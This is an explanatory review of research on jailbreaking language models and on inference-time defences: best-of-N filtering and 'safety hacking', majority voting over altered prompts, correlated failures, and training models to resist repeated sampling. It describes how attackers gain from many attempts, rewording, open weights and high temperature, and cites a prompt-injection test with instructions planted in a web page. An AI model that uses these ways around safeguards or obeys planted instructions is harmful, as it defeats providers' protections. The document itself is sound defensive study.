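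How much protection this gives depends on how often complying answers are correct. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) measured this by making a model refuse questions with known answers, including school mathematics, and then jailbreaking it. The "tax" is the share of the original model's accuracy that is lost, counting only the questions the jailbroken model answers. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that across 28 jailbreaks the average loss was 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 7.7% for the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. If 90% of complying answers are correct, the novice in the example does nearly as well as the expert, so providers can rely less on this protection as models improve.

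How easily an attacker can check a model's outputs also depends on the harm. Anyone can judge a threatening letter by reading it, because the text itself does the damage. An attacker can often test malicious code by running it, much as a mathematician can use a proof checker. Testing instructions for a biological or chemical process takes materials, skill and time, and a mistake may be dangerous, so a lack of expertise limits the attacker most in this case.

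### Which side has the advantage?

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that people testing Anthropic's defences had made 198,000 attempts by January without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on many different requests. In April, after researchers had developed a stronger method of attack, the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The two results concern different companies' systems, so they don't measure a decline in security, but they show that many failed attempts are weak evidence of how well a system will resist a different kind of search.

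Defences also burden legitimate users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks. For Claude Fable 5, released in June, the company set its classifiers to block many likely harmless cybersecurity requests, including some from programmers, so that a small classifier error would allow only low-risk help.

The same episode supports the case for providers. After researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier within three weeks. It blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed 63% of the time. But a classifier may block the same request every time, and Anthropic says the answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker. A hundred blocked attempts would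 also give the provider plenty of evidence against the account.

Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a severity scale that rates a jailbreak as less serious if it takes skilled prompting and many retries. The need for skill is an obstacle to attackers, but a script can make the retries with almost no human effort, so many retries should lower the rating only where the provider can notice and stop them.

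On a hosted model, plain repetition favours the provider more than the formula implies, because repeated attempts are a warning sign. Attackers do better when they can find a good prompt in few attempts, or practise on a different model that nobody monitors. If the weights are public, attackers can make as many attempts as their computing resources allow, and no provider can see the attempts, ban the attacker or patch the model.

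## Can sampling many answers and filtering them make a model safer?

A provider can use extra computing power for safety by making the model reason for longer, or by sampling several answers and choosing which one the user sees. If 10% of the answers to a prompt are harmful, the chance that 11 independent samples are all harmful is one in 100 billion. The provider then only needs to tell the harmful answers from the safe ones.

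In the simplest version, the provider ranks the answers by safety alone. *Saffron-1* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B, with a small safety classifier from Meta as the scorer. Without the defence, a strong jailbreak method succeeded on 66% of the requests in one test set and 89.7% in another. Best-of-N lowered these rates to 28.5% and 58.2%. Beam search and tree search did worse for the same amount of computing, because the classifier had to score many unfinished answers. Qiu and colleagues then trained a reward model that scores every possible next token in one call, which lowered the rates to 17.5% and 40.9%. The model wrote at most 32 tokens per answer, so these tests cover only how an answer begins. The defence also works only on hosted models, since anyone who runs open weights can leave it out.

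A scorer that measures only safety can score a useless answer to an ordinary question as highly as a good one. Providers therefore often use one model to reject unsafe answers and another to rank the rest.

### The filtered pipeline

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, analyse this pipeline in its basic form.

1. Draw N independent answers from the reference model.
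2. Reject every answer that the safety filter flags.
3. Return the survivor with the highest reward-model score, or nothing if no answer survives.

With a perfect filter, the user would never see a harmful answer, and sampling more answers would only make it less likely that the filter rejects all of them. Real filters make mistakes. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested several filters on the same items from public safety benchmarks, about half of them harmful. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, a widely used classifier, missed 34.5% of the harmful items, and Google's ShieldGemma 9B missed 50.2%. Many of the items were user prompts or remarks about social groups, and ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so a provider's own miss rate could be quite different. General-purpose models used as filters varied even more. One missed 8% of the harmful content but flagged 85% of the harmless content,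 while another missed 54% and flagged 10%.

A filter that misses some harmful answers still lowers the maximum probability that the pipeline returns one. The earlier limit of 1 − (1 − p)^N still applies, but p is now the probability that a sample is harmful and passes the filter. If one answer in a thousand is harmful and the filter misses 34.5% of those, the limit at N = 1,000 falls from 63% to 29%. With this filter, the provider can draw about three times as many samples for the same limit. But at N = 10,000 the limit rises to 97%, and the reward model determines how close the pipeline comes to it.

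### Contamination and amplification

Wachi and colleagues use the term safety hacking for returning an unsafe answer that passed the filter. They separate two causes, contamination and amplification. Contamination, written κ, is the share of unsafe answers among those that pass the filter. If 5% of all answers are unsafe, and the filter misses 34.5% of those and passes every safe one, κ is 1.8%. A provider who picked at random from the answers that passed would return an unsafe one 1.8% of the time, whatever the value of N. Amplification is the further increase in that rate when the reward model scores the unsafe answers that passed higher than the safe ones.

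Best-of-N returns only the top scorer, so amplification depends on the upper tails of the scores. For any score t, let Ψ_A(t) be the probability that a single sample is a safe survivor scoring above t, and Ψ_B(t) the same for an unsafe survivor. The search certainly returns an unsafe answer if no safe survivor scores above t and at least one unsafe survivor does. The probability of an unsafe result is therefore at least

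(1 − Ψ_A)^N − (1 − Ψ_A − Ψ_B)^N

The search certainly returns a safe answer in the opposite case, where a safe survivor scores above t and no unsafe one does. This gives an upper limit of

1 − (1 − Ψ_B)^N + (1 − Ψ_A − Ψ_B)^N

Both bounds hold at every t, so a provider can look for the value that makes each one tightest.

Suppose 1% of all samples are unsafe answers that pass the filter and score above 5, and no safe answer that passes scores above 5. The probability of an unsafe result is then at least 63% with N = 100 samples and at least 99% with N = 500. If one sample in 10,000 is a safe answer that passes and scores above 5, the lower bound at N = 500 only falls to about 94%.

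Wachi and colleagues also prove that the probability of an unsafe result approaches one as the number of samples N grows if there is some threshold, which may rise with N, for which two things hold. The expected number of safe answers that pass the filter and exceed the threshold must approach zero, and the expected number of unsafe ones must grow without limit. In that case, the filter's overall accuracy makes no difference to the outcome.

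Their starkest example has only two possible answers. Suppose the model gives a safe answer 99.99% of the time and an unsafe one 0.01% of the time, the filter passes both, and the reward model scores the unsafe answer slightly higher. The filter and the reward model are each wrong on only one answer in 10,000, so their average errors are tiny. But best-of-N returns the unsafe answer whenever it appears among the samples, which happens only 1% of the time at N = 100 but 63% of the time at N = 10,000 and 95% at N = 30,000. In general, if the unsafe answer has probability ε, the root-mean-square errors are proportional to √ε, and on the order of 1/ε samples are enough to make an unsafe result likely. So no average accuracy short of perfection is safe at every N.

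### A rare class with noisier scores

This can happen even if the reward model doesn't prefer unsafe answers on average. Wachi and colleagues simulated a case in which 39% of samples are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass it, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. Among the answers that pass, the safe ones have a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2. The reward model adds a random error to each answer's true reward, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

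At N = 1, the pipeline returned an unsafe answer 2.3% of the time, excluding cases where no answer passed the filter. At N = 8,192, it did so 99.96% of the time, and the average true reward fell from 0.79 to 0.20. In a search of that size, about 3,200 safe answers and 82 unsafe ones pass the filter. The best safe score is typically about 1.5, and the best unsafe score about 2.6. The highest of many normal draws rises in proportion to the standard deviation but only very slowly with the number of draws, so the larger errors in the unsafe answers' scores more than offset their smaller number.

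The control runs support this explanation. When both groups had errors of 0.2, the rate of unsafe results fell to zero by N = 32, so a large N alone did no harm. When the unsafe group's errors were 0.6, the rate was 69.7% at N = 8,192. Choosing at random among the survivors kept the rate near its original level throughout.

### The test on language models

Wachi and colleagues then drew 256 answers from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for each of 714 test prompts, taken from three public collections of harmful requests. Llama Guard 3 8B filtered the answers, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. A separate classifier from HarmBench served as the judge. They repeated the ranking on the same answers with a different reward model, Skywork, and in another run replaced the filter with ShieldGemma 2B.

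The table shows how often the pipeline returned an unsafe answer when at least one answer survived filtering. The last two columns split the result at N = 256 by cause, and the totals are slightly off because of rounding.

| Filter and reward model | Unsafe at N = 1 | Unsafe at N = 256 | No safe survivor | Unsafe survivor outscored the safe ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
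| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

With a single sample, the result is unsafe only if the one answer that survives filtering is unsafe. With 256 samples, a safe answer almost always survives, so nearly all unsafe results come from the reward model selecting an unsafe answer over a safe one. The Beaver reward model did this often enough to more than cancel the benefit of extra samples, while Skywork did not. This is probably due in part to Beaver's origin in Safe RLHF, a project that trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm. A reward model that measures only helpfulness can favour an answer that complies with a harmful request.

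The increase with Beaver is modest for 256 times as many samples, and far from the certainty of the limiting case. All the prompts were harmful requests, so the rates for ordinary users would be much lower. The HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, as Wachi and colleagues acknowledge. But the comparison between reward models is strong evidence because nothing else changed. A provider can't judge the pipeline by testing the filter alone, and should measure unsafe results at the N it plans to use.

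Returning no answer is a good outcome for a harmful request, but it happens less often with more samples. In the ShieldGemma run, the filter rejected every answer for 14.2% of requests at N = 1 but only 1.3% at N = 256. If those cases count as safe, the share of requests with an unsafe result rose from roughly 10.4% to 14.6%, a larger increase than the table shows.

### What a coverage limit can do

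Amplification requires the search to concentrate on a few high-scoring answers, so a provider can limit it by limiting the concentration. Wachi and colleagues measure this with the coverage coefficient, C, taking random choice among the survivors as the reference. Random choice itself has C = 1. They prove that the probability of an unsafe result differs from κ by at most

√((C − 1) · κ · (1 − κ))

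If κ is 1% and C is 2, the pipeline returns an unsafe answer at most 11% of the time, however many samples it draws. For best-of-N without ties, C is about half the number of survivors, so the same formula gives a limit of 71% with 100 survivors and no useful limit with 200.

Wachi and colleagues keep C small by applying pessimistic sampling to the answers that pass the filter. In the simulation, the strongest setting they tested kept the rate of unsafe results between 1.5% and 2.4% at every N, well below the limit of about 34% that the formula guarantees.

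A coverage limit can't undo contamination. At C = 1 the rate of unsafe results is exactly κ, and to go lower the provider would have to know which survivors are unsafe. The limit protects against a bad ranking, but it also restricts how far a good reward model can push the rate below κ. With Skywork at N = 256, pessimistic sampling returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for ordinary best-of-N.

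Only a better filter reliably lowers κ. An unsafe answer should have a safety score of 0, but it passes if its score is at least the threshold b, so each unsafe survivor adds at least b² to the filter's total squared error. If ε_g is the filter's root-mean-square error and q is the share of answers that pass, κ is at most ε_g²/(b²q). With an error of 0.1, a threshold of 0.95 and 80% of answers passing, this upper bound is 1.4%. These results assume independent samples, so they don't cover sequential or blockwise search.

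### Subtracting a penalty

A hard filter ignores how far an answer is from the threshold. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, instead rank every answer by

r − λc

where r is the reward model's score, c is the score from a cost model trained to estimate harm, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The provider first chooses a budget for the average cost. The method then samples answers to a small set of prompts and estimates the λ that just meets the budget. Raising λ can't increase the average cost of the distribution that they optimise, so a simple binary search finds the value.

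One test of the method used best-of-N on Llama-3.2-3B, with the penalty weight λ calibrated to 0.6. Two separate evaluation models scored the results on 1,024 prompts. With no penalty the answers were very harmful, and with λ = 2 they were much less helpful but only slightly safer. Best-of-N at λ = 0.6 gave the best balance of helpfulness and safety of any tested method that didn't change the model's weights, but training with Safe RLHF did better.

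The budget limits only the average cost, so a hundred answers with an average cost of 0.1 could include 99 with a cost of zero and one with a cost of 10. Under the penalty, at λ = 0.6, an answer can offset one extra unit of cost with 0.6 extra units of reward. A harmful answer can therefore be selected if the reward model overrates it enough or the cost model underrates its harm, and a larger N produces more such answers. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports over 90% safe answers at N = 10 using a different penalised score, but warns that increasing N may stop helping when the models have errors.

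A second evaluation by Chittepu and colleagues is less encouraging. When GPT-4o mini rated the same answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, its ratings hardly changed with λ, even when there was no penalty. The researchers argue that GPT-4o mini barely distinguishes between the two qualities. Its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the evaluation models, so a gain in safety and a loss in helpfulness could cancel out. That is plausible, but the evaluation models come from the same family as Beaver and may share errors with the cost model, which was trained on that project's data. Human ratings of the same answers would show which explanation is right.

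### A guarantee of near-certain safety

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, aim to keep every answer within a safety limit. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives each answer a safety budget and subtracts a penalty for each token as the model writes. Penalties are never negative, so an answer that has used up its budget can't recover, and the method gives it an infinite penalty, however useful it is. Ji and colleagues prove that if the best strategy has a finite expected penalty, its answers stay within the budget with probability one.

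The proof applies to an ideal strategy and takes the cost function as given. In practice, InferenceGuard uses a form of beam search in which a small network predicts whether an unfinished answer will stay within its budget. It met the budget on 100% of test prompts with Beaver-7B-v3, which already had safety training, but on 91.04% with Alpaca-7B, which had none, so the practical search can fall short of the theorem's guarantee.

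Ji and colleagues also measured safety with the cost model that defines the budget, so the 100% figure means that no answer exceeded the budget according to that model. If the cost model gives a harmful answer a low cost, InferenceGuard can return it without breaking the guarantee, which is another form of contamination. An attacker would look for these answers, but Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks to future work.

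### Voting over altered copies

Open-ended answers seldom match closely enough for majority voting, but a provider can have a judge label each answer and count the labels instead. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early defence of this kind. It makes several copies of the user's prompt, changes a small random share of the characters in each, and runs the model on every copy. A judge labels each answer as harmful or not, and the system returns a random answer from the majority group. The idea is that an adversarial prompt often depends on an exact string of characters, so small changes break it.

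Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of being harmful, and the provider draws 11 independent samples. An attacker who sees all the answers has a 69% chance of getting at least one harmful one. If the provider instead uses a majority vote, the result is harmful only when six or more of the answers are, which has a 0.03% chance of happening. The vote helps only when each answer is more likely to be safe than harmful. If each has a 60% chance of being harmful, the majority is harmful 75% of the time.

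These figures assume a perfect judge, but a provider that had one would do better to discard the harmful answers than to vote. If a filter passes every safe answer but misses 34.5% of harmful ones, then 3.7% of the answers it passes are harmful when p = 0.1. Choosing at random among those answers keeps the chance of a harmful one at 3.7% instead of amplifying it.

Robey and colleagues backed SmoothLLM with a mathematical guarantee. The defence succeeds when at least half of N independently altered copies of a prompt lead to harmless answers, so its chance of success depends on N and on α, the probability that any one copy does. To calculate α, they assumed that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that this assumption rarely holds. On two 7-billion-parameter models, attack success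 fell steadily as they changed more characters but didn't reach zero. Their replacement guarantee allows for a small remaining chance that the attack succeeds, which the provider has to measure for each model and attack. It doesn't cover attackers who adapt to the defence.

Researchers now use SmoothLLM mainly as a baseline. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak defences, included it among nine existing methods for comparison, and *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) tested it against an attacker who knows how the defence works. Random typos are also a weaker defence against requests that persuade the model through their meaning, because typos usually leave that meaning intact.

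### When the samples fail together

The 0.03% figure is the most fragile part of the argument for voting, because it assumes that every prompt has the same 10% rate. If the rate varies between prompts, a harmful answer to one copy makes harmful answers to the others more likely. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading advice from language models, uses a standard formula for such votes. The rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters p(1 − ρ)/ρ and (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between any two votes. Applied to 11 samples with an average rate of 10%, it gives these results:

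| Correlation (ρ) | At least one harmful | Most harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 0.03% |
| 0.1 | 54% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 37% | 5.4% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 8.1% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes a harmful majority more than 40 times as likely as it would be with independent samples. The row for 0.5 matches the Beta(0.1, 0.9) benchmark used earlier, in which most prompts almost never succeed and a few nearly always do. Correlation lowers the chance that an attacker gets the one harmful answer they need, but it also raises the chance that the majority a defender relies on is harmful.

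Extra samples help little after that. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of voting in competition mathematics, counts N correlated attempts as N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones, so eight attempts at ρ = 0.3 count as 2.6. *Odds Law* (2026) notes that this number can never exceed 1/ρ. It also proves that with unlimited votes, the error rate equals the probability that a shared cause makes most voters wrong. In the example with ρ = 0.3, unlimited samples would reduce the chance of a harmful majority only from 5.4% to 4.5%. The remaining 4.5% are prompts on which the model usually gives a harmful answer.

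Using several different judges doesn't remove the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine language models was worth only 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1% of the test), but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

A provider can also refuse a prompt when fewer than half of the sampled answers are flagged as harmful. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that the best threshold depends on how serious false alarms are relative to misses and on how often the voters err together. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, with independent errors, refusing after one flag among 11 answers would block 10.5% of harmless prompts, and requiring two flags would block 0.5%. Requiring a second flag doesn't help if the judge's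 errors all fall on the same prompts.

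## Can a model be trained to withstand repeated sampling?

Filters and votes don't change the model, and they fail on prompts where it usually gives a harmful answer. A developer can instead train the model for repeated sampling. Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward of a single answer, which may not improve the best or worst of several. Suppose one model always gives answers worth 0.7, while another averages the same by giving answers worth 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest. With four samples, the second model gives at least one perfect answer 99% of the time, so it works well with best-of-N. An attacker looking for a bad answer also benefits, because at least one of the four is worthless 76% of the time.

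### Rewarding ranks

Balashankar and colleagues judge a model by its inference-time win rate, which is how often its result scores higher than the reference model's when both use the same search. They prove that for any search, the reward can be changed so that ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty finds the best model for that search. The exact change depends on the model being trained and requires a sum over every possible answer, so their practical method, InfAlign-CTRL, approximates it in three steps.

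1. Calibrate the reward by replacing each answer's score with u, its estimated quantile among the reference model's answers.
2. Transform u with a function chosen to suit the search.
3. Run standard reinforcement learning on the transformed reward.

Calibration lets developers choose the function using little compute. If no answers tie, quantiles are spread evenly for every model and scorer, so the win rate and KL divergence of an ideally trained model depend only on the function, the search and the strength of the penalty. Balashankar and colleagues could therefore compare functions on a toy model whose answers are numbers between 0 and 1.

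### Why the top and the bottom need different rewards

The slope of the function at u determines how much training rewards a small improvement to an answer of that rank. In best-of-4, a small improvement changes the result only if the answer is the best of its four and the reference model's best answer ranks just above it. At the start of training, the first condition has probability u³ and the second has density 4u³. Any of the four answers could improve, so the ideal slope is 4 × u³ × 4u³ = 16u⁶. In worst-of-4, the answer must be the worst of its four, so the ideal slope is 16(1 − u)⁶ by the same reasoning. Both slopes are 0.25 at the median. The best-of-4 slope rises to 16 at the top rank (u = 1), and the worst-of-4 slope rises to 16 at the bottom rank (u = 0).

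The ideal slopes change as the model improves, so Balashankar and colleagues calculated the best functions iteratively. Two simpler functions work almost as well as these, exp(10u) for best-of-4 and −exp(−10u) for worst-of-4. Under −exp(−10u), moving an answer from the bottom to the 10th percentile raises the reward by 0.63, while moving it from the median to the top adds less than 0.01. Training with this function therefore strongly rewards avoiding the worst answers, with little added reward for improving good ones, whereas exp(10u) mainly rewards making good answers better.

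The table applies their formulas to four ideally trained models, each with a KL divergence of 0.19 nats from the reference model, the same as best-of-2. The win rates compare each model with the reference model under the same search. The last column gives the chance that 1,000 samples include an answer as bad as the reference model's worst 1%.

| Reward | Win rate, one answer | Win rate, best-of-4 | Win rate, worst-of-4 | A worst-1% answer in 1,000 samples |
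|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 68% | 71% | 75% | 93% |
| log u | 67% | 67% | 80% | 9.5% |
| exp(10u) | 63% | 77% | 60% | 99.9% |
| −exp(−10u) | 63% | 59% | 82% | 0.2% |

The model that is best for one kind of search is mediocre for the other, so a developer has to choose between them. The second and fourth rows differ little in worst-of-4 win rate, and the gap becomes clear only over a thousand samples. These figures assume that the harmful answers score lowest and that training is perfect. Real training would probably not get close to 0.2%, because the worst answers stop appearing among the training samples as they become rare.

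### What the experiments found

Balashankar and colleagues trained PaLM-2 S, a Google model from 2023, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations and on summaries of Reddit posts. They compared InfAlign-CTRL with reinforcement learning on raw scores, two methods of distilling best-of-N, and IPO, which optimises the ordinary win rate. At similar KL divergences, InfAlign-CTRL beat the best rival's best-of-N win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and up to 8% on summaries, and the best rival's worst-of-N win rate by up to 5% on harmlessness. The functions that worked best for N = 4 in the toy model also worked best here. On helpfulness, exp(5u) was the better of the two exponentials for best-of-2, as in the toy model, and both beat the rival methods at N = 2, 4 and 32.

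These gains are modest, and they don't show how well the model would resist an attack. The judge was the larger PaLM-2 M, which matched human preferences only about 77% of the time. The largest N was 32, while studies of attacks use up to 10,000 attempts. Worst-of-N also repeats a fixed prompt, whereas attackers can change theirs. Most importantly, a win rate doesn't measure how often a model causes harm, because the trained model can win a worst-of-4 comparison even if both models' worst answers are dangerous.

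### Distilling best-of-N into the model

Best-of-N distillation trains a model so that one of its answers is about as good as the best of N from the original model. The search happens during training, so the model no longer has to generate N samples for every request. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) tested such a method on summarisation and on Google's Gemma models. They trained the model to match the best-of-N distribution by reducing the KL divergence in both directions. One direction penalises the model for missing answers that best-of-N would give, and the other for giving answers that best-of-N wouldn't.

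A developer can then distil the resulting model again. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that one round can at most match best-of-N from the original model, while further rounds can exceed it. If the scorer stays the same and each round is exact, two rounds of best-of-4 equal best-of-16, and five rounds equal best-of-1,024. Repeated distillation can therefore over-optimise, just as a large search can.

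Distillation also improves the worst answers if the reward model scores them low. Best-of-2 distillation, the log u row in the table, has a worst-of-4 win rate nearly as high as that of the model trained for worst-of-4. If the harmful answers are the lowest-scoring 1%, a model that matched the best-of-4 distribution exactly would give a harmful answer once in 100 million answers.

A trained model only approximates that distribution, though. Suppose it still gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples. This error adds less than 0.001 nats to the KL divergence in either direction, so training only weakly penalizes it. An attacker who makes 10,000 attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

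If the reward model ranks harmful answers near the top, training a model to imitate best-of-4 sampling can make those answers up to four times as common when the model is sampled only once. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes a similar risk in a training method that samples 160 interactions per round and learns from the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring. Even an unlikely harmful strategy can enter training this way if it scores well.

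### Training for success at N

For mathematics and code, developers can train a model directly for pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, as in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) extends the idea to graded scores, such as the number of tests a program passes, by training for the highest score among k attempts. Training for a search can work better than training on its outputs. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024), a small Gemma model trained for best-of-N sampling solved more competition mathematics problems with that method than one trained to imitate the best of 16 samples.

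The cost can be a lower success rate on single attempts. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, explain why. The derivative of 1 − (1 − p)^k with respect to the per-prompt rate p is

k(1 − p)^(k−1)

and training for pass@k weights each prompt by this amount. With k = 16, a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time gets about 28,000 times the weight of one it solves half the time. On any single prompt, improving pass@k and improving pass@1 require the same change to the model. But all prompts share the model's parameters, so a change that helps with hard prompts can hurt easy ones. If the hard prompts have enough weight, pass@k rises while pass@1 falls.

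Optimising pass@k for a particular k isn't always the best way to improve it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its method of combining training signals from many values of k beat a method that optimised pass@16 directly, even at k = 16.

The same derivative creates a problem for a defender who trains a model to minimise attack success at N. Let p now be the chance of a harmful answer on each attempt. With N = 1,000, a prompt with p = 1/10,000 gets a weight of 905, but one with p = 1/100 gets only 0.04. An attacker with 1,000 attempts will almost certainly break the second prompt anyway, so a small improvement to it barely changes the objective. Training would therefore concentrate on prompts that are already nearly safe and neglect those that fail most often. A defender could avoid this by starting with a small N and raising it as the failure rates fall.

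*CARM* (2026) notes the same bias in a mathematics test that counts a problem as solved only if all k answers are correct. This measure mainly reflects problems the model solves reliably, and it can rise while the model gets worse at other problems. In one of the paper's runs with Qwen3.5-9B, about 70% of single answers were correct, and all 16 answers were correct about 44% of the time. If every problem had the same 70% success rate, the second figure would be 0.4%. The paper warns against reading such consistency as resistance to adversarial prompts.

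### Failures too rare to sample

A model can't learn to avoid a failure that never appears in its training data. GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, samples a group of answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful and each group has 16 answers, 98% of groups contain no harmful answer. When every answer is safe and gets the same safety reward, the group provides no information about how to make the model safer.

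The same thing happens when every answer is unsafe. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) shows that the terms of the objective that don't depend on safety then determine how the model changes. One of these terms encourages varied answers, so the model spreads probability over different unsafe answers without becoming safer.

Several researchers give bad outcomes more weight when they do appear. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) aims to keep a model's good behavior intact through later fine-tuning, and its objective is

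−λ log E[e^(−r/λ)]

where r is the reward, E is the average over the model's answers, and a smaller λ puts more weight on low rewards. If r is an answer's rank u and λ = 0.1, this average contains the same exp(−10u) as the worst-of-4 reward. Two different aims, surviving repeated sampling and surviving later training, therefore lead to nearly the same penalty on bad answers.

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) constrains the whole distribution of harm scores, whereas Safe RLHF constrains only the average. One version puts all the weight on the most harmful answers. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way gave safe answers 97% of the time, compared with 93% for Safe RLHF, according to the cost model used in training. It was less helpful than the Safe RLHF model and its average harm score was slightly worse, but its most harmful answers were much less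 harmful. Its advantage was less clear on HarmBench requests with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Its answer was less harmful in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, with the rest tied, and these rates varied by several points between training runs.

In related work, *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues, 2026) trained models to avoid bad outcomes in comparisons with another model's answers. Safety win rates improved with no statistically significant loss in the ordinary preference win rate. But neither this study nor the test by Chittepu and colleagues measures success at N. Chittepu and colleagues also pool answers to many prompts, so their worst answers may come mostly from a few prompts that fail often rather than from rare failures on many prompts.

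In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found a way to learn from failures that never occur in training. They told a model to keep a password secret and scored each prompt by the probability that the model would reveal it, which is informative even if the model never does. They used the riskiest prompts in a small set to forecast the highest risk in a much larger one, then trained the model to make the forecast accurate. To stop the model from becoming riskier, they allowed only changes that lowered a prompt's risk.

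Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered worst-case risk about as much as minimising the risk directly did. The method requires failures whose probability can be estimated without waiting for them to happen. Estimating that probability is easy for a password or an offensive first word, but much harder for dangerous advice that could be worded in countless ways.

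### Does more diversity help attackers?

*Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) argues that safety requires consistent answers while creative work requires varied ones. Training for best-of-N allows variety because only one sample has to be good. If the reward ignores the other samples, some of them can be harmful. But an attacker benefits only if the variety includes harmful answers, and a model could write a hundred different stories while refusing a dangerous request every time.

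Post-training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* (2026) found that GRPO did this on school mathematics problems. The training methods it compared differed clearly on pass@1 but not on pass@8 or pass@32, so measuring success within N attempts can miss changes in variety.

The clearest evidence of reduced safety comes from raising the temperature. Howard, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, tested seven open models on 2,650 prompts, about half of which warranted a refusal. They first recorded which prompts each model refused when it always chose the most likely token. At a temperature of 2, the models still refused 91.9% of those prompts on average when sampled once. When sampled ten times, they gave at least one coherent answer other than a refusal to between 14.5% and 38.2% of those prompts, depending on the model. Some of those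 prompts were harmless, so these figures overstate the rate of harmful answers.

Howard and colleagues then kept the high temperature but added a check before sampling. The software starts writing the most likely answer and compares its opening with known refusals. If the answer continues as a refusal, the user gets it. Otherwise the software discards it and samples at the high temperature. This raised the share of preserved refusals to 98.3% and added only 2% to 4% to the typical response time for other prompts. The check always gives the same result for a given prompt, so an attacker gains nothing by repeating a request that it catches. But a reworded request gets a new check, and anyone who runs an open model can switch the check off.

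## Does more compute favour the attacker or the defender?

An attacker can use more compute to make more attempts, while a defender can use it to let the model reason longer about each request or to train the model against more attacks. If each attempt has a small probability p of success, an attacker needs about 0.7/p attempts for an even chance of succeeding. That is about 69 attempts at p = 1% and 138 at p = 0.5%, so a defence that halves p doubles the number of attempts the attacker needs.

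Whether the defender benefits from lowering p, the probability that a single attack attempt succeeds, depends on how much compute the reduction takes. Suppose p falls in proportion to D^(−s), where D is the defender's compute. The number of attempts an attacker needs then rises in proportion to D^s. When both sides double their compute, the defender gains if s is above 1 and the attacker gains if it is below 1. With s = 0.5, for example, doubling D raises the number of attempts needed by only 41%.

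Developers and attackers also use compute at different times. A developer uses compute for training once, and the training protects every later request. Longer reasoning uses extra compute on every request, including harmless ones, while an attacker uses compute on each attempt.

### Letting the model reason for longer

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, at several levels of reasoning effort. They did not train the models on the attacks or tell them what kind to expect.

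In most of the tests, the right response was unambiguous and the attacker controlled part of the text that the model read. One test used prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the model in material such as a web page or an email. The model had to answer a factual question from a web page where the researchers had planted instructions to output a particular word instead. For a given amount of attacker effort, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In a few tests it rose first, probably because the model needed some reasoning to do what the attacker wanted.

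Another test applied 35 known jailbreaks to each of 60 harmful requests and averaged the safety scores of the worst 10% of answers. This average approximates the result for an attacker who knows in advance which jailbreaks work best on each request. It improved almost steadily as the model reasoned more.

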